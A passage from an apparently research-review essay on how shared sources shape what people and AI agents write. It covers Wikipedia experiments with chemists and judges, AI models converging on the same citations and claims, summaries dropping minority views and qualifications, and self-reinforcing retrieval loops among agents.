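Thompson and Hanley tested for borrowed wording rather than counting citations, because only about 0.01% of scientific articles cite Wikipedia directly. They used cosine similarity, the measure of word overlap from the newspaper studies, to compare each Wikipedia article with papers in 50 leading chemistry journals, published either in the six months before the upload or in a six-month period that began three months after it. The students had also written the held-back articles, so the researchers could measure how similar the literature became to articles that nobody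 could read.

The average similarity was about 1.48 on a scale where 100 means identical word use, because most papers in the journals were unrelated to any given article. Similarity to the held-back articles fell by 0.026 points as chemists moved on to other subjects, while similarity to the uploaded articles rose slightly. The two changes differed by 0.033 points, or about 2% of the starting level.

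This average is tiny, but the effect on closely related papers was larger. The number of papers as similar to an article as the closest 4% rose by about 7%. From this, Thompson and Hanley estimate that each Wikipedia article influenced about 250 papers to some extent. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from one publisher to the whole journal market.

The wording changed most in introductions, where scientists describe earlier work, and there were only weak signs of change in methods sections. Chemists may have used Wikipedia more to put their research in context than to design it. But many would have chosen their methods long before the experiment began, so the study could easily have missed an effect on research design.

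Papers cited in the uploaded articles also went on to receive 91% more citations than papers cited in the held-back articles. This estimate comes from 107 papers and is less secure than the wording result. The effect was clear in two statistical models designed for counts, but it was not distinguishable from zero in an ordinary regression. Some scientists may have found the papers on Wikipedia and read them, while others may have copied the references after reading only the Wikipedia article.

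A second set of 45 articles, on statistical methods in economics, drew less than a thirtieth as many views as the first. Thompson and Hanley judged this test too small to be informative and put the details in an appendix, so the main finding rests on one field.

The rise in similarity doesn't establish that diversity fell. The literature drifted away from topics that had no Wikipedia article, so an article may have prolonged interest in a subject that chemists might otherwise have neglected. Similarity could also have risen because many papers adopted the same account of a subject they would have discussed anyway, and the measure can't distinguish between these explanations.

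### New articles on court decisions

Irish judges support their rulings by citing earlier cases as precedents. In *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested whether Wikipedia affects which cases these judges cite. Ireland suited the experiment because Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish court decisions.

Law students and faculty wrote articles on 154 decisions of the Irish Supreme Court. The researchers had paired decisions that came from the same year and area of law and had similar citation records. They published one article from each pair, chosen at random, and withheld the other. Most of the 77 published articles went online in May 2020, and the data end that December, so the main comparison covers only about seven months.

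Publishing an article about a case raised citations to that case by 0.12 a month, or 23% of the average before the experiment. The evidence for this overall effect is marginal (p = 0.07, the probability of a result at least this large if the articles had no effect). In an earlier version of the study, the estimate was 39%.

The effect was much clearer in the High Court, which hears many cases for the first time. Citations there rose by 0.129 a month, or 66%, and the result remained when the researchers removed any one pair of cases. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court showed no effect.

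Thompson and colleagues suggest that workload explains the difference between the courts. The High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, while the higher courts had one for every 26. People may be most drawn to Wikipedia when they have little time to read the original decision. But the experiment didn't vary workload, and the courts also hear different cases.

In *Trial by Internet* (2022), the earlier version, Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues also tested for borrowed wording by comparing each article with later judgments that cited its case. Judgments became more similar to the published articles than to the withheld ones. Some of this similarity could have arisen because both texts quoted the same decision, so the researchers removed the quotations from the articles and repeated the test. The effect remained, which suggests that the students' own descriptions had influenced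 the judgments.

Judges may not have read the Wikipedia articles, since lawyers could have used them to prepare arguments that judges then repeated. The 2022 version argues that judges or their clerks probably looked at Wikipedia, because articles increased citations that supported a judge's conclusion but not citations to cases the judge rejected or distinguished. Both kinds should have risen if lawyers on both sides were the only users. This evidence is fairly weak, since only 2% of the citations were negative and the difference between the two effects had a p-value of 0.07. The 2024 version accepts that the articles may have influenced judgments in several ways.

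The articles had received only 56,733 views in total by January 2022, fewer than 750 each. But almost every one was the first result when someone searched for the case by name, and Google showed text from the articles beside its results. The experiment therefore measured the combined influence of an encyclopedia and the search engines that promoted it.

It is less clear whether judges cited a wider or narrower set of cases. After publication, High Court citations to the cases without articles fell by about 0.13 a month, while citations to the cases with articles barely changed. Thompson and colleagues attribute the general fall to court vacations and the pandemic. But Wikipedia could also have drawn some citations away from the cases it didn't cover. If so, part of the measured effect comes from those cases losing citations rather than the others gaining them.

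### Why influence is not the same as narrowing

These experiments show that changing a shared source changes what its users write, which the content studies could not establish. A common source can therefore give people's wording, citations and opinions a shared part, like the shared part of the errors in the effective-number formula. The experiments don't show how large this shared part is compared with the differences that remain.

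None of these experiments can show that a shared source reduces the total range of views, because none compared people who use one source with similar people who each use a different one. AP's subscribers shared the same dispatches with each other both before and after the ban. Everyone could read the same Wikipedia before and after the new articles appeared, and a new article may add a view as well as crowd one out.

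The evidence on error is also indirect, because nobody planted a false statement to see whether it would spread. Law faculty and students under faculty supervision wrote the court articles with access to the relevant legal materials, and doctoral students wrote the chemistry articles. Readers might have accepted a mistake as readily as accurate information, but a judge or chemist who knew the subject might have caught it.

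### From editors and judges to AI agents

Some of the conditions that made these sources influential also apply to AI agents. Like High Court judges, agents often work under limits that make a short summary attractive, though the limits are more on cost and text length than on time. They also depend on search systems to find sources. A digest that ranks first for a query could influence many agents even if few people read it.

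Agents are also likely to resemble people in being influenced by shared sources they don't credit. Newspapers often printed AP text without credit, and chemists almost never cited Wikipedia. An agent can cite a primary source that it has read about only in a digest, so counting the sources in agents' answers could overstate how independent their evidence is.

The shared source also influenced some people in these experiments more than others. Left-leaning editors followed AP's change more closely, and appeal judges seem to have ignored Wikipedia. Agents with different models or instructions might differ just as much in their response to a changed digest, but agents with the same model and instructions probably would not.

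Djourelova's results on public opinion are a poor guide to agents themselves and more relevant to the people who use them. Frequent readers saw AP's wording repeatedly and carried their opinions into other conversations. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks will use a corrected digest the next time it looks, unless it reads an old stored copy. But its users may keep the opinions they formed from its earlier answers, and they may see the same wording in answer after answer without knowing that an editor chose it.

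## Experiments on what AI systems select and leave out

People wrote the AP dispatches and Wikipedia articles in the experiments on shared human sources, but language models now write many digests, and ranking models select which passages an agent reads. An agent can get something like a second opinion from another company's digest if the models behind the two digests select different material. Otherwise, the second digest will leave out much the same things as the first.

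### Eleven models pick from the same papers

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI models choose references. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, which trains a small AI model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, reassigned the publication years, and hid the journals and citation counts, so that a paper's fame could not influence the choice.

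Each model wrote 120 short texts, half of them literature reviews and half position pieces. For each text it was given 30 of the papers, drawn at random, and could cite at most ten. The limit was essential because in trial runs without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from random ones. Drawing the papers at random also kept search engines from influencing which papers the models received, and meant that each paper came up about 30 times.

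The twelve most-cited papers, a tenth of the total, received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the citations, compared with the 15.6% expected if the models had picked at random. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, whereas random choice would have left almost none. Invented references did not affect these results, because they were rare and the researchers removed them first.

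The eleven models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, largely favored the same papers. Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how far each model's citation rate for each paper was above or below chance, then compared these preferences between models. The average correlation was between 0.65 and 0.71, depending on how they corrected for noise. Models from the same company agreed only somewhat more (0.77 to 0.83) than models from different companies (0.63 to 0.70). When a paper appeared in a set of 30, all eleven models cited it in 2.5% of cases and none did in 19%. If the models had chosen independently, all eleven would have cited it in only about five cases in a million, and none would have in roughly 1%.

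These results also measure how similar the reading lists are, because the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of a pool of lists rises by a fixed amount each time two lists share a paper. For two lists of two papers each, the index is 0.25 if they share nothing, 0.375 if they share one paper and 0.50 if they are identical. High concentration across many agents' pooled lists therefore means low diversity between agents.

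### Why mixing models helps only a little

A service could reduce the overlap by spreading its requests over several models, but dividing them evenly among all eleven would still leave about 72% of an average model's excess overlap. The formula for averaging correlated errors, r + (1 − r)/n, gives nearly the same figure, 73%, for a correlation of 0.7 and eleven models. If the models' preferences were unrelated, only 9% would remain.

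Alemohammad and colleagues then searched for the best mixture of models, choosing the weights on half of the prompts and testing them on the other half. The best mixture still kept 55% of the excess. It used only the three models with the weakest preferences and dropped the other eight. Combining models added little, since the best single model alone brought the excess down to 60%. A service that wants varied selections may therefore gain more from testing which model's selections are least concentrated than from buying access to several models. The result also weakens the case for ensembles, because combining models removes only the preferences they don't share.

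### Where the shared preference comes from

The models favored papers about the core methods of knowledge distillation and neglected applied ones. For example, "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" did well, while a paper on 3D object detection did badly.

Because the papers were real, the models might have recognized them from training and remembered which ones other researchers cite. To test this, Alemohammad and colleagues had all eleven models reword every title and abstract, then repeated the experiment with GPT-5 mini. For the four rewrites that best changed the wording while keeping the meaning, GPT-5 mini's preferences correlated at 0.96 or more with its original ones. In another test, they moved each title and abstract to a different paper's record, with that record's invented author and year. Preferences followed the text almost entirely. The invented author details still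 explained about 5% of the variation, mostly through the surname, even though they had assigned surnames at random.

Rewording rules out memory of exact phrases as an explanation for the agreement, but not memory of ideas. The models may have learned which work the field considers important, or they may use similar criteria to judge whether a paper looks citable. They agreed much less about papers that other models had written. In a later stage with eight models, the correlation was 0.68 for real papers and 0.20 for AI-written ones, although each model still preferred some AI-written papers to others. Selections from AI-written digests might therefore be less uniform than selections from primary sources, but the experiment covered only papers.

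Agreement also seems to depend on the task. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how models and experts assessed research on microbes that cause cancer. The models tended to stress the same limitations of a paper, while the experts raised different, complementary ones. In long answers more generally, however, two models overlapped about as much as two experts did.

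### Would experts have chosen the same papers?

Agreement among the models would be a sign of competence if the papers they favored were the most relevant. To test this, Alemohammad and colleagues gave eight experts 53 of the same 120 sets of papers, with the same limit of ten. The experts' top tenth of papers received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% for random choice and 24.5% to 31.9% for the models on the same sets. Two models' lists shared about twice as many papers as expected by chance, while an expert's list and a model's list shared about three, the number expected by chance.

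The experts only picked papers, while the models also wrote texts. The result was the same when the models only listed papers, so the writing task doesn't explain the gap.

The evidence on experts is still thin, because one of them completed 41 of the 53 sets. The result mainly shows that this person's choices followed no stable pattern, which could mean an open mind or hasty work. It can't show that experts disagree with one another. The researchers got a similar result without that expert, but from only 12 sets. They estimate that the test could have missed a preference among the experts up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's.

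The experiment also covered only one research topic and only papers already given to the models. In practice, a search engine selects those papers first, and its ranking could add to the models' shared preference or offset it.

### Counting the claims in an answer

AI systems can choose the same references and still make different claims. Wright and colleagues examined claims directly, collecting 1.7 million answers and 70 million claims. They found that retrieval makes answers more diverse, but this result depends on their counting method.

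A language model split each answer into claims, three sentences at a time. A second program put two claims in the same group if each implied the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "In 1989, the Berlin Wall came down" would belong together. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" would not, because it implies the first claim but the first doesn't imply it. To save time, the program compared each claim with only the six most similar ones. In an automated check, it missed about 14% of the claims that belonged in a group. Missed matches make text look more diverse than it is, and they could inflate the measured diversity of web pages more than that of model answers if web authors word the same fact in more ways.

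The researchers also had to allow for rare claims, because two hundred answers may include nearly every claim a repetitive model would make but only some of those a more varied model would make with more prompts. They estimated each sample's coverage, which is the chance that the next claim would belong to a group they had already seen. The estimate relies mainly on claims that appear only once. If 100 claims in a sample of 1,000 appear once, coverage is about 90%. They then cut the samples with higher coverage down to the lowest coverage that any model reached, so that they could compare the models fairly.

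The web pages often fell short even of that level, so the 18.7% lead that Google's results had over GPT-5 is a minimum. But this figure covers up to 40 pages combined, and few people read 40 pages on one topic. The measure also counts true and false claims equally, so higher diversity doesn't always mean better information.

The rise in diversity from older models to newer ones was largest for GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Alibaba's Qwen family did not follow this trend. Larger models were less diverse. Medium-sized models had an average diversity score of about 910, while small models scored 219 higher and large ones 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more of their training text and so repeat the same facts however someone words the question.

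When models answered from memory, diversity was similar for topics from most countries. Adding web pages raised diversity most for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China, and for general topics. The researchers ran their searches from the United States, so they may have missed good local sources on other countries. An agent whose search service has the same bias would have the same problem, whichever model it runs on.

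For eight countries, they also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. In five countries, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones. In the other three, the difference was not significant. All the questions were in English, so the results don't show what a person asking in Japanese or Portuguese would get.

Wright and colleagues measured the diversity of each model's answers separately. Two models could each give varied answers and still make the same claims as each other, so the rising trend in diversity is compatible with the shared preferences found in the citation experiment.

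### Which solutions models stop mentioning

*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well. The researchers asked 29 versions of models for the best or most promising response to climate change, using 64 differently worded prompts and repeating each one 50 times. They then sorted the answers into 48 topics to find out which subjects had disappeared, which a diversity score doesn't show.

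Post-training made renewable energy far more common, especially in large models. The odds that a large post-trained model would mention it were about 45 times the odds for a small model without post-training. For example, if the small model mentioned it in 10% of answers, the large one would mention it in about 83%. Political and social approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy became less common.

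Fast, low-cost models from leading developers, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku, again included nuclear energy and mentioned carbon pricing more often. However, they mentioned political and economic alternatives even less than the smaller models did. Developers' choices can therefore restore one subject while reducing mentions of another.

Peter and colleagues see a bias toward technical fixes, but their second test, on poverty and homelessness, only partly fits that explanation. Post-training again narrowed the answers, making retraining workers a more common suggestion and reforming landlords' practices a rarer one. But it also made a universal basic income, which is not a minor technical change, a much more common suggestion.

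Asking a model to brainstorm very different solutions before answering reduced some of the extremes, but political and economic alternatives remained rare. ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically for climate questions, kept more of the original spread of topics, though it too neglected alternative economic systems.

Some narrowing was probably inevitable, because many of the prompts asked for a single best solution in one sentence, and a model that follows instructions well will name only the solution it rates highest. The comparison with models that had no post-training also can't show which topics deserved more attention. As in the citation experiment, the models' selections were most alike when space was short. Digests are short by design, so the same may happen with them. However, Peter and colleagues gave the models no retrieved text, which might have brought the missing topics back.

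### Whether summaries keep minority views

Summaries of many people's opinions are a clear test of what AI systems leave out, because researchers know exactly what went into them. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,000 Americans about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Eighteen language models summarized each set of opinions, and a scoring program rated how well each summary represented each person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

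Every model represented the self-described minority less well. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. Zhu and colleagues also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as a comment that tariffs help restart conversations about race. For these opinions, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When they picked the same number of opinions at random, the gap was at most 0.002, so group size alone doesn't explain the result.

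The two methods mostly picked out different people. Many of those who thought they were in a minority had fairly ordinary opinions but expressed them with more uncertainty, and many people with unusual opinions didn't think of themselves as a minority.

These gaps are small, and it is reasonable for a summary to give more space to views that more people hold. An average score also doesn't measure how many views were left out entirely. The scoring program's ratings correlated only moderately with people's own (about 0.48), though much better than those of the general-purpose models the researchers tried as judges. For shared digests, it is more worrying that the gap had the same direction in all 18 models, because a second summary from a different model would probably favor the same opinions.

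### Whether they keep qualifications

The evidence on lost qualifications is stronger. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping a quantity, restating a past-tense result as a general truth, and turning a finding into advice. For example, "the drug reduced pain in 75% of participants" might become "the drug reduces pain" or "doctors should prescribe the drug".

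Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The number of summaries that contained one depended heavily on the model and on whether the researchers only asked for a summary or also told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
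| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, worked better. Setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but it also makes a model give nearly the same summary every time.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries. The expert summaries did not differ detectably from the articles in this respect.

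Some broad conclusions are correct, because some results apply beyond the people in a study, but Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether a summary went further than its source. Summaries from the three Claude models they tested did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. The large differences between models suggest that developers can reduce the problem. The newest models tested date from early 2025.

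One possible cause is that models rate sweeping statements as more credible than people do. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and scientists did, including conclusions with no stated limits. A model with that tendency might be more likely to leave out qualifications.

Some caution may also be missing from the source text. According to *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read only the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The effect appeared only in some fields, and the test used one model and one publisher's journals. Many agents can't get past journal paywalls, so they read only the abstract. A digest made from abstracts could therefore lose qualifications twice, first when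 the researchers write the abstract and again when a model condenses it.

### Whether they skip later passages

Summaries also favor the beginning of a text, but only slightly. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how closely summaries of product reviews and news interviews matched each part of their source. Similarity averaged 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. About 4% to 8% of summaries favored the beginning over the middle by at least 5%.

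*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes another pattern, found in earlier research, in which many models ignore the middle of a long source. In a parliamentary debate, whether a summary mentions a member could therefore depend on when they spoke. Order may matter less when a model summarizes many short comments. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues as evidence that it does matter, but Zhu and colleagues found no meaningful effect.

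Even a slight bias toward the beginning of a report could matter more in a shared digest than in separate summaries. If agents summarize the report separately, some may include a warning from its last page, but if they all rely on a shared digest that omits the warning, none of them will see it.

### People who learn from AI summaries

Even a summary that omits nothing may make its readers more alike. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* reports seven experiments that the marketing researchers Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran with 10,462 people. In most of them, participants learned about a practical topic from either an AI summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice for a friend.

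*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning and put less thought into the advice they wrote. Across the experiments, people who learned from web links wrote longer advice that varied more from person to person.

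To rule out the possibility that ChatGPT had simply given its users a narrower set of facts, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people identical information, either as a set of linked websites or as a single summary. In another experiment, everyone used Google, but some saw its AI Overview, a summary above the search results, and others saw the usual links. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports that the summaries led to shallower knowledge in both experiments. Independent readers who didn't know how each participant had learned about the topic found the advice written by summary users less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

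So the form of a source can affect what people do with it, even when the facts are the same. Melumad attributes this to effort, because people who use web links have to compare and combine the sources themselves, and each person does so differently. The participants were paid volunteers whose reward didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so people with more at stake might put more effort into either kind of source.

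This explanation may not apply to agents. An agent doesn't lose interest after reading a summary, and its developer can require it to open every source. Limits on cost and text length could still make it stop early, but those limits are adjustable.

Human readers also differ from one another in ways that agents may not. Two gardeners who read the same web pages bring different experience to them, so their advice becomes more distinct when they combine the sources themselves. Two agents running on the same model have no such differences unless their instructions or users supply them. Agents on different models may also pick out the same points, if their choices resemble those in the citation experiment. Sending agents back to the primary sources could therefore restore less variety than it would among people, though it would still recover facts that the digest had left out.

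A direct test would give many agents the same facts, either as separate sources or as one digest, and compare their answers. It would need several models to separate the effect of the digest from the tendencies of any one model.

The human results apply more directly to the people who use agents, because an agent's answer is itself a summary. Adding links to the answer may not help much. Melumad and Yun also tested a version of ChatGPT that showed web links beside its answers. Melumad reports that people who had read its summary had little motivation to explore the original sources and still learned less deeply than people who used an ordinary Google search.

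## Simulations of agents that read from and write to one store

In the experiments on selection, models chose from fixed material, but on the web, an agent can read what other agents have written. For example, someone might ask an agent for the best laptops and publish the answer as an article, which a search service later gives to another agent. If the first agent left out a good laptop, the second is a little more likely to leave it out too.

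Researchers simulate this feedback loop with a store, a collection of texts that models read and add to. In each round, the models read from the store and answer a question, and some of their answers go into the store before the next round. These simulations can show which facts and names disappear, unlike the numerical aggregator in Acemoglu and colleagues' theory.

### How the loop differs from retraining

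A better-known loop changes the model itself. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained repeatedly on its own output loses variety and eventually writes text unlike the original data. They called this model collapse. Druck and Smith explain one cause with a die in *RAG Collapse* (2026). Someone who rolls a fair die ten times has about a 16% chance of never getting a 2. If that happens and they reweight the die to match those rolls, it will never land on 2 again.

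Adding texts to a shared store changes what the agents read but not the model itself. The damage should therefore be easier to undo, because removing the added texts would bring back the earlier answers. But it could happen faster, because a model is trained on a large part of the internet, while an agent may answer from ten pages, so one new page can make up a tenth of its evidence.

### Three models and 20 posts about cryptocurrency

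Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, started with a store of 20 human posts about cryptocurrency, of which seven were positive, seven neutral and six negative. They used three small models, from the American company Meta, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and asked each for one sentence on the future prospects of Bitcoin. Every round had the same steps:

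1. Each model reads a random half of the store.
2. Each model answers the question 40 times.
3. One answer from each model joins the store.

Each round adds three model-written posts to the store, and no post is ever removed. Model-written posts outnumber the human posts after seven rounds and make up 90% of the store after 60.

To compare the models, the researchers used software that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They averaged the lists for each model's 40 answers and measured the distance between the averages for each pair of models. They then combined the three distances into one figure:

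‖D‖ = √[2(d₁₂² + d₁₃² + d₂₃²)]

Here d₁₂ is the distance between models 1 and 2, and so on. Over 60 rounds, the figure fell from about 20 to about 5. If the three distances were equal, each would have fallen from about 8 to about 2.

The answers became more similar over the rounds. At first, Meta's model predicted that the price would stay around $30,000 while markets waited for news on interest rates. DeepSeek's model cited adoption by companies such as PayPal and Tesla, and Mistral's cited regulation and new digital currencies. By round 60, all three predicted mainstream adoption, with more institutions and users, and mentioned regulation, volatility and security. The DeepSeek and Mistral sentences were identical except for two verbs.

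Each final answer covers themes that earlier appeared in different models' answers, so individual answers may have become more diverse even though the differences between models nearly vanished. The final answers no longer mention the price, the interest rates or the company names. Each model's own 40 answers also became nearly identical. Wang and colleagues regard this convergence as neither good nor bad in itself.

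The experiment covered one question and three small models. Some of the convergence might have occurred even if people had written all the new posts, because the models read larger samples in later rounds. In the first round, each model read 10 of 20 posts, so the models may have differed partly because they drew different posts. By the end, each read about 100 of 200, and random samples of that size resemble each other more closely.

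Wang and colleagues also studied a mathematical simplification in which each "model" is a mixture of fixed bell curves and learns only how much weight to give each curve. They proved that, once the store is large, the expected difference between two such models shrinks to about 37% of its previous size in each round. The proof assumes the store starts empty, so it can't show whether human writing would slow the convergence.

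### One model that reads its own articles

Druck and Smith tested stronger models on 1,019 questions. They work for Graphite Growth, which advises on visibility in AI search and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Most of the questions asked the models to compare named things, such as the best Twitch streamers, and the rest asked for general advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding.

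Each simulation began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question. A model used these pages to answer the question ten times. The researchers then had a model expand one or more answers into online articles without changing their substance, and used the articles as sources for the next round.

A comparison question counted as collapsed when all ten answers in a round named exactly the same things. An advice question counted as collapsed when another model classified every sampled pair of answers as paraphrases. By these tests, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse.

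The three designs differed in how quickly the model's own articles replaced the original pages. The table gives results for GPT-5.2 Chat, the model Druck and Smith used to compare the designs, on 101 comparison questions and 57 advice questions.

| Design | What the model reads | Rounds | Comparison questions collapsed, start and end | Advice questions collapsed, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
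| Replace All | Only its own articles after the first round | 10 | 3%, 88% | 30%, 91% |
| Replace One | One more of its own articles each round, in place of an original page | 20 | 3%, 88% | 21%, 95% |
| Search | The ten passages that a search tool ranks highest, from the original pages and its own articles | 30 | 2%, 77% | 32%, 75% |

The search version is the most realistic because the original pages stay available and compete with the new articles. Nearly a third of its advice questions already met the definition of collapse at the start, so the comparison questions give clearer evidence. In a larger test of this version with the standard GPT-5.2 model, 74% of 742 comparison questions and 83% of 102 advice questions ended in collapse. Collapse also occurred with other companies' models in the Replace One design, where it affected 80% of comparison questions with Gemini 3 Pro and 92% with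 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

As a control, Druck and Smith ran the simulation without adding any self-written pages. The answers varied only as much as expected from random wording, and they did not collapse. The self-written pages therefore probably caused the collapse, which Wang and colleagues could not establish with their design.

Chance strongly influenced which names survived. Before the loop began, GPT-5.2 named the streamer xQc in half of its answers. After five rounds, it named xQc every time and had dropped Ninja, whom it had often mentioned at first. Nine repeated runs of the same question ended with different sets of names. Even names that appeared in every initial answer dropped out about 7% to 10% of the time.

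As in the restaurant model from the debate on monoculture, separate stores may each settle on a different list, and someone who compares them will still find most of the names. Agents that share one store all get the same list, with the same chance inclusions and omissions. But the simulations don't show that the surviving answers are worse, because questions about the best streamers have no agreed answer to check them against.

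No new human writing enters any of these stores. On the real web, people would keep publishing reviews, corrections and news about new streamers. Druck and Smith left this out because it would have required many more assumptions, and they expect AI-written text to make up a growing share of the web anyway. Their results show what effects the loop can have without new human writing, but not how often those effects occur online.

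### Why a model's own pages carry so much weight

A single self-written page was often enough for a question to collapse. In the Replace One design, 23% of comparison questions had collapsed after the model read one of its own articles among the original pages, compared with 29% when it read only its own articles.

The models cited these self-written articles far more often than the other pages. In the first round that included one, their citation rate was 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for original pages that a detection program classed as AI-generated and 7.4% for human-written ones. AI authorship in general is therefore an unlikely explanation. The program classed about 40% of the original pages as AI-generated, yet few comparison questions had collapsed at the start.

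Quality explains only part of the gap. GPT-5.2 rated the self-written articles higher for relevance and for answering the question directly. But among pages with top marks for relevance, directness and organization, the citation rate was still 38.2% for self-written articles and 13.3% for the originals. After adjusting for eight quality ratings, Druck and Smith estimate that self-authorship adds 26 percentage points.

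They suspect that models prefer their own work, but they can't tell whether this comes from the style or the content. Each article gives the answer that the same model had just given to the same question, so the model may find it convincing again. They didn't test whether a model still prefers its own article when the article gives a different answer, or whether one model favors another model's articles. The second test matters most for a store that agents from several companies share, because a preference limited to a model's own text would affect only some of the store's readers.

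Search tools can strengthen the effect before any model reads a page. In Druck and Smith's search version, the tool returned self-written passages more often than their share of the store would predict. *Spiral of Silence* (2024), an earlier simulation, similarly reports that model-written text came to dominate the search results over repeated rounds, while the influence of human text kept declining.

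Collapse was less likely for questions whose first answers named more different things, and when searches returned shorter passages. Druck and Smith suggest filtering out AI-generated pages, removing near-duplicates or instructing models to favor variety, but tested none of these. Filtering would also miss an article that a person wrote using a list from ChatGPT.

### What only one agent knows

A discussion among agents is a small version of the same loop, because every message joins a transcript that all of them read. The discussion could improve their answers if each agent contributes something the others lack. To test whether human groups do this, psychologists use "hidden-profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favor a wrong answer and the facts only one member knows reveal the right one.

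In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave such tasks to groups of AI agents. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. North Hill therefore looks like the worst choice.

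Each agent also knows one other fact. The river is just below the bridge to West City, and a dam upstream is about to release water. A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving only the driveway to North Hill. No agent can work this out alone, and none knows that the others have different information.

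The researchers collected 65 tasks of this kind in a benchmark called HiddenBench and tested 15 models. After discussion, groups chose the right answer 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The groups tended to agree on what the shared facts suggested before the unshared facts came up.

People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% when people had all the facts. GPT-4.1 went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% with all the facts. Discussion helped larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents less, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although Li and colleagues used only five tasks for groups of that size.

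The agents could use the facts once they had them. When the researchers made every agent state everything it knew in the first round, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding a "secretary" agent, which summarized the discussion after each round but couldn't supply facts that no agent had mentioned, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 24.1% and Gemini's to 71.3%.

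A simple change to the discussion worked better for GPT-4.1. Accuracy rose to 80% when each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used software to choose which agent should speak next and whether to ask it for evidence, a clarification or a challenge. Across 12 models, this worked better than fixed turn-taking.

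### What a summary of the discussion should keep

In response to these results, a digest maker might keep the facts that the fewest agents mentioned. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by condensing discussions into short notes for a model that made the final decision. On HiddenBench, the model chose the right answer about 5% of the time when the notes contained only the facts that every agent knew, and about 91% of the time when they contained only the private facts.

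HiddenBench favors choosing rare facts because it is designed so that those facts point to the right answer. Imel and colleagues therefore wrote tasks in which both useful and misleading facts were sometimes private and sometimes shared. On these tasks, choosing the rarest facts worked no better on average than choosing at random. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, accuracy was 64.0% for the rarest facts and 64.5% for random ones. Accuracy depended on how strongly the facts in the notes, taken together, favored the right option. A digest that includes little-known claims can therefore mislead its readers if those claims support the wrong answer.

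The deciding model also gave extra weight to facts labeled as held by many agents. Removing the labels, or reassigning them at random, raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points when the shared facts were misleading and the useful ones private. The researchers had given every agent the same shared facts, so the agents had not discovered them independently. A model could make the same mistake by treating a hundred agents that repeat one digest as a hundred confirmations.

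When agents talked freely instead of following a script, the final model did worse with the full transcript than with no notes. The discussion had lost the useful evidence before anyone summarized it. Agents that read only one digest face a worse problem than these groups, because they may have no private facts to share.

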